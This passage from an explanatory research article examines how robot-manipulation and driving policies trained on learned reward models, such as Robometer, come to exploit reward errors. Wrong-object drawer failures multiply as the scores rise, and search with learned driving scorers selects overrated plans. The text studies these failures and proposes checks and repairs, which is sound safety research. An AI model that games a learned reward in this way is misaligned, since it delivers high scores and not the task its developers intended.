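where r(τ) is the run's reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only differences in reward matter. If one run scores 0.43 more than another and β is 0.5, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e^0.86, or about 2.4.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. The overall average was 0.32, which puts the other failures at about 0.18. With β = 0.5, the calculation is:

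| Outcome | Old share | Score | exp(score/β) | Old share × exp(score/β) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the average of all attempts. Wrong-object failures average 0.61, well above the overall average of 0.32, so they become more common along with successes, even though successes score slightly higher. Other failures become less common.

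As the policy improves, that overall average rises. In this example, the share of wrong-object failures would grow until the average reached 0.61. At that point, β would be about 0.11 and these failures would make up 37 per cent of attempts. Stronger optimisation would then reduce their share, because successes score 0.03 more than they do.

This last prediction assumes that every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score. Real scores vary, and under strong optimisation the highest ones matter most. Among about 21,000 attempts from the study with the different starting policy, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. Strong optimisation can therefore replace successes with wrong-object failures.

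Luo and colleagues observed this with a more restricted policy, which could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that determine how the arm moves. In one training run, Robometer's average score over 64 test attempts rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In this case, the usual check on the success rate would have caught the problem.

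The formula is better at predicting the direction of a change than its size. The researchers applied it to the actual scores of the starting policy's 512 test attempts, choosing β to match the observed gain in reward. It predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the measured rises over eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For another reward, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, but the measured gain was 16. One reason for such errors is that the formula only redistributes probability among behaviours the starting policy already shows, whereas training can also produce new ones.

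### A check before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so developers can use it before they train anything. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the starting policy on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Expect trouble if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

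This took 120 to 512 attempts in their experiments, about a tenth or less of one training run. A person can label that many videos of a real robot by hand.

The last step is harder than it looks because it requires deciding which attempts compete with each other. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it should be compared with the overall average. The second task was to stack a bright red cube on a block while another cube stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so attempts that stacked the wrong cube took the place of attempts that stacked the right one. These failures therefore had to be compared with successes.

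Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position than from the first. The researchers predicted the effect of this difference in three arrangements before training on any of them.

| Position of the correct cube | Colour of the other cube | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly the same red | Rise | 20% | 69% |
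| Second | Nearly the same red | No rise | 18% | 0% |
| First | Nearly the same red, or blue | No rise | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first two arrangements, swapping the cubes determined whether training removed the mistake or more than tripled it. In the third, the policy trained with both colours and had a single position preference for both. Averaged over the two colours, Robometer's scores favoured the correct cube's position.

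The second arrangement also shows how the check could go wrong. Stacks of the wrong cube averaged 0.52 there, compared with 0.34 for all attempts, so a developer using the overall average would have predicted a rise in such stacks. The correct comparison was with successes, which averaged 0.73. A developer who misunderstood how the starting policy chose between cubes would have made the wrong comparison and rejected a reward that worked well.

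The check was right in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. This is a good record, but the studies cover only two tasks, and eight of them use Robometer in some form. The check also works only for mistakes that someone has thought to label. If nobody had defined a wrong-object failure, those attempts would have been grouped with other failures, where Robometer's average score looks fine.

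### Repairing the reward

Stopping training earlier doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the benefit along with the harm. In the study with the different starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 after 10 rounds of training. After 40 rounds, they had risen by 3.8 and 8.4 points. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the correct instruction makes the problem worse, because the resulting score ranks most wrong-object failures above successes.

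Another approach is to give no reward whenever the robot moves an object that the instruction doesn't name. Nearly all successful attempts also nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre, so they would earn no reward under this rule. Training with it reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

In the study with the different starting policy, a small classifier trained on 384 attempts labelled by outcome raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score worked about equally well, so Robometer added no measurable benefit beyond the classifier alone. However, the classifier needs separate labels for each task.

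Luo and colleagues' main repair needs no outcome labels. After an attempt, the program loads the simulator's stored state for each of the eight frames that Robometer receives. It puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the frames again and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened an upper drawer that the instruction didn't name, the drawer looks untouched in the new frames, and the robot appears to have achieved nothing.

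In the drawer task, rendering the frames again with objects moved back lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The check then predicted no problem, and training on the new reward gave almost the same results as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had made wrong-object stacks more common, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and wrong-object stacks disappeared. When the researchers rendered the frames again without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still increased, so the change must come from putting the objects back and not from a side effect of rendering.

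Re-rendering needs a simulator, because a real robot can't film the same attempt again with one drawer moved back. The policies trained this way transfer to a real arm, as the first table shows. However, a simulator that tracks the position of every object can often measure success directly, and in the drawer task the repaired reward did no better than rewarding true completion. Re-rendering would be more useful for tasks where positions are available but success is hard to define, such as arranging a table neatly, but nobody has tested it on such a task. Re-rendering would also miss some mistakes that involve the right object, such as putting it in the wrong basket.

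### Low error and bad policies

The drawer results concern particular models and tasks, but there is also a general mathematical reason not to trust a low average error. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) compare two quantities. The error is the average difference between the learned and the true reward over the distribution that the training data comes from. The *regret* is how much true return is lost by following the policy that is best under the learned reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible policies. They prove two results:

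- If the data distribution gives every combination of state and action some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret.
- For any fixed error above zero, however small, there are data distributions that allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret.

The second result applies when some bad policy relies on actions that are very rare in the data. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and reaching for or pulling the upper drawer makes up 1 per cent of the recorded steps. The true reward for these steps is 0, but the model gives them 1. If it is accurate everywhere else, its average error is only 0.01. A policy that only pulls at the upper drawer then earns the highest possible score from the model without ever opening the middle one.

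The average error would have to be below 0.01 to rule out this particular mistake. Robots can face an enormous number of situations, nearly all of them rare in any dataset, so guaranteeing a good policy is likely to require a far smaller error than anyone can achieve. Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems remain when training penalises departures from a reference policy, as β does in the reweighting formula.

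These worst-case results show that a reward model with low error can lead to a bad policy, not that a typical one will. Luo and colleagues' check is useful partly because it examines a specific reward and a specific starting policy, and that combination may be safe.

A learned reward that has trained one good policy can still fail when it is used to train another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues reused learned rewards to train new policies from random starting points, and demonstrated failures in both simple grid-like problems and continuous control. This is a particular concern for methods such as VICE, because their corrections cover the mistakes that one policy made, and a new policy may make different ones.

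### The missing experiment in driving

There appears to be no published driving experiment like the one with the drawers. Such an experiment would train one policy on a learned reward and another on the true score, then check whether a specific kind of bad driving became more common only with the learned reward. Chen and colleagues came closest by training the same planner on DriveReward's predictions and on the rule-based score. But they reported overall scores and subscores, which can hide an increase in one kind of mistake, as a success rate can.

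In *IRL-VLA*, Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on a learned copy of the extended PDM score. They combined the reward with a term that keeps the policy close to human driving, and tried three weights for that term. The figures below come from the rule-based benchmark, and higher is better.

| Training | Progress | No at-fault collision | Staying on the road | Total score |
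|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 98.3 | 92.4 | 74.4 |
| Imitation weight 1.0 | 96.7 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 73.9 |
| Imitation weight 0.5 | 96.2 | 96.9 | 91.3 | 74.9 |
| Imitation weight 0.1 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 73.4 |

Progress rose sharply for all three policies, but their collision and road subscores fell, and two ended with a lower total score than before. This would be expected if the policies had learned to exploit the reward, but the reward's formula could also explain it. The paper describes the learned reward as a weighted sum of the predicted subscores, so extra progress can make up for a collision, which the benchmark's own formula prevents. The policies may therefore have responded correctly to a reward with the wrong formula. Chen and colleagues' rule-based training also increased progress but led to somewhat more collisions. Without a policy trained on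 the true score, nobody can tell how much of the change came from errors in the learned predictions.

Better evidence comes from systems that search for high-scoring paths while the policy stays fixed. In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) start from a planner's chosen path and draw 64 variations of its acceleration and steering. They keep the eight that a learned scorer rates highest, draw 64 more that resemble those, and repeat. As in policy training, the search moves towards whatever the scorer rates highly.

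Some scorers trained to rate a fixed set of paths seemed good at ranking those paths, but searching with them produced worse driving than not searching at all. Searching with a scorer trained on freely generated paths raised the extended PDM score of one weak planner from 34.7 to 49.8, and that of the strongest planner from 54.6 to 56.3. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues also penalise paths that differ greatly from the original, because the scorer is more reliable for paths close to it.

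Giving a learned scorer more paths to choose from can also lead to a worse choice. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set of candidate paths for six planners. The best path in the set improved, but the path that a single learned scorer selected got worse. A larger set contains more good paths but also more bad ones that the scorer overrates. The margin for error can be small. In one scene, moving the requested endpoint by 5 centimetres changed the PDM score from 100 to 0.

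Their own method accepts most changes only if two separate scorers both predict an improvement. On about 12,000 test scenes, it repaired 51 per cent of the plans that had originally scored zero. But the share of plans scoring zero fell only from 1.63 to 1.13 per cent, which implies that the search ruined roughly two acceptable plans for every five failures it repaired. A search can keep the original plan when the scorers disagree, whereas policy training changes the policy itself, so a mistake in the reward can affect every later drive.
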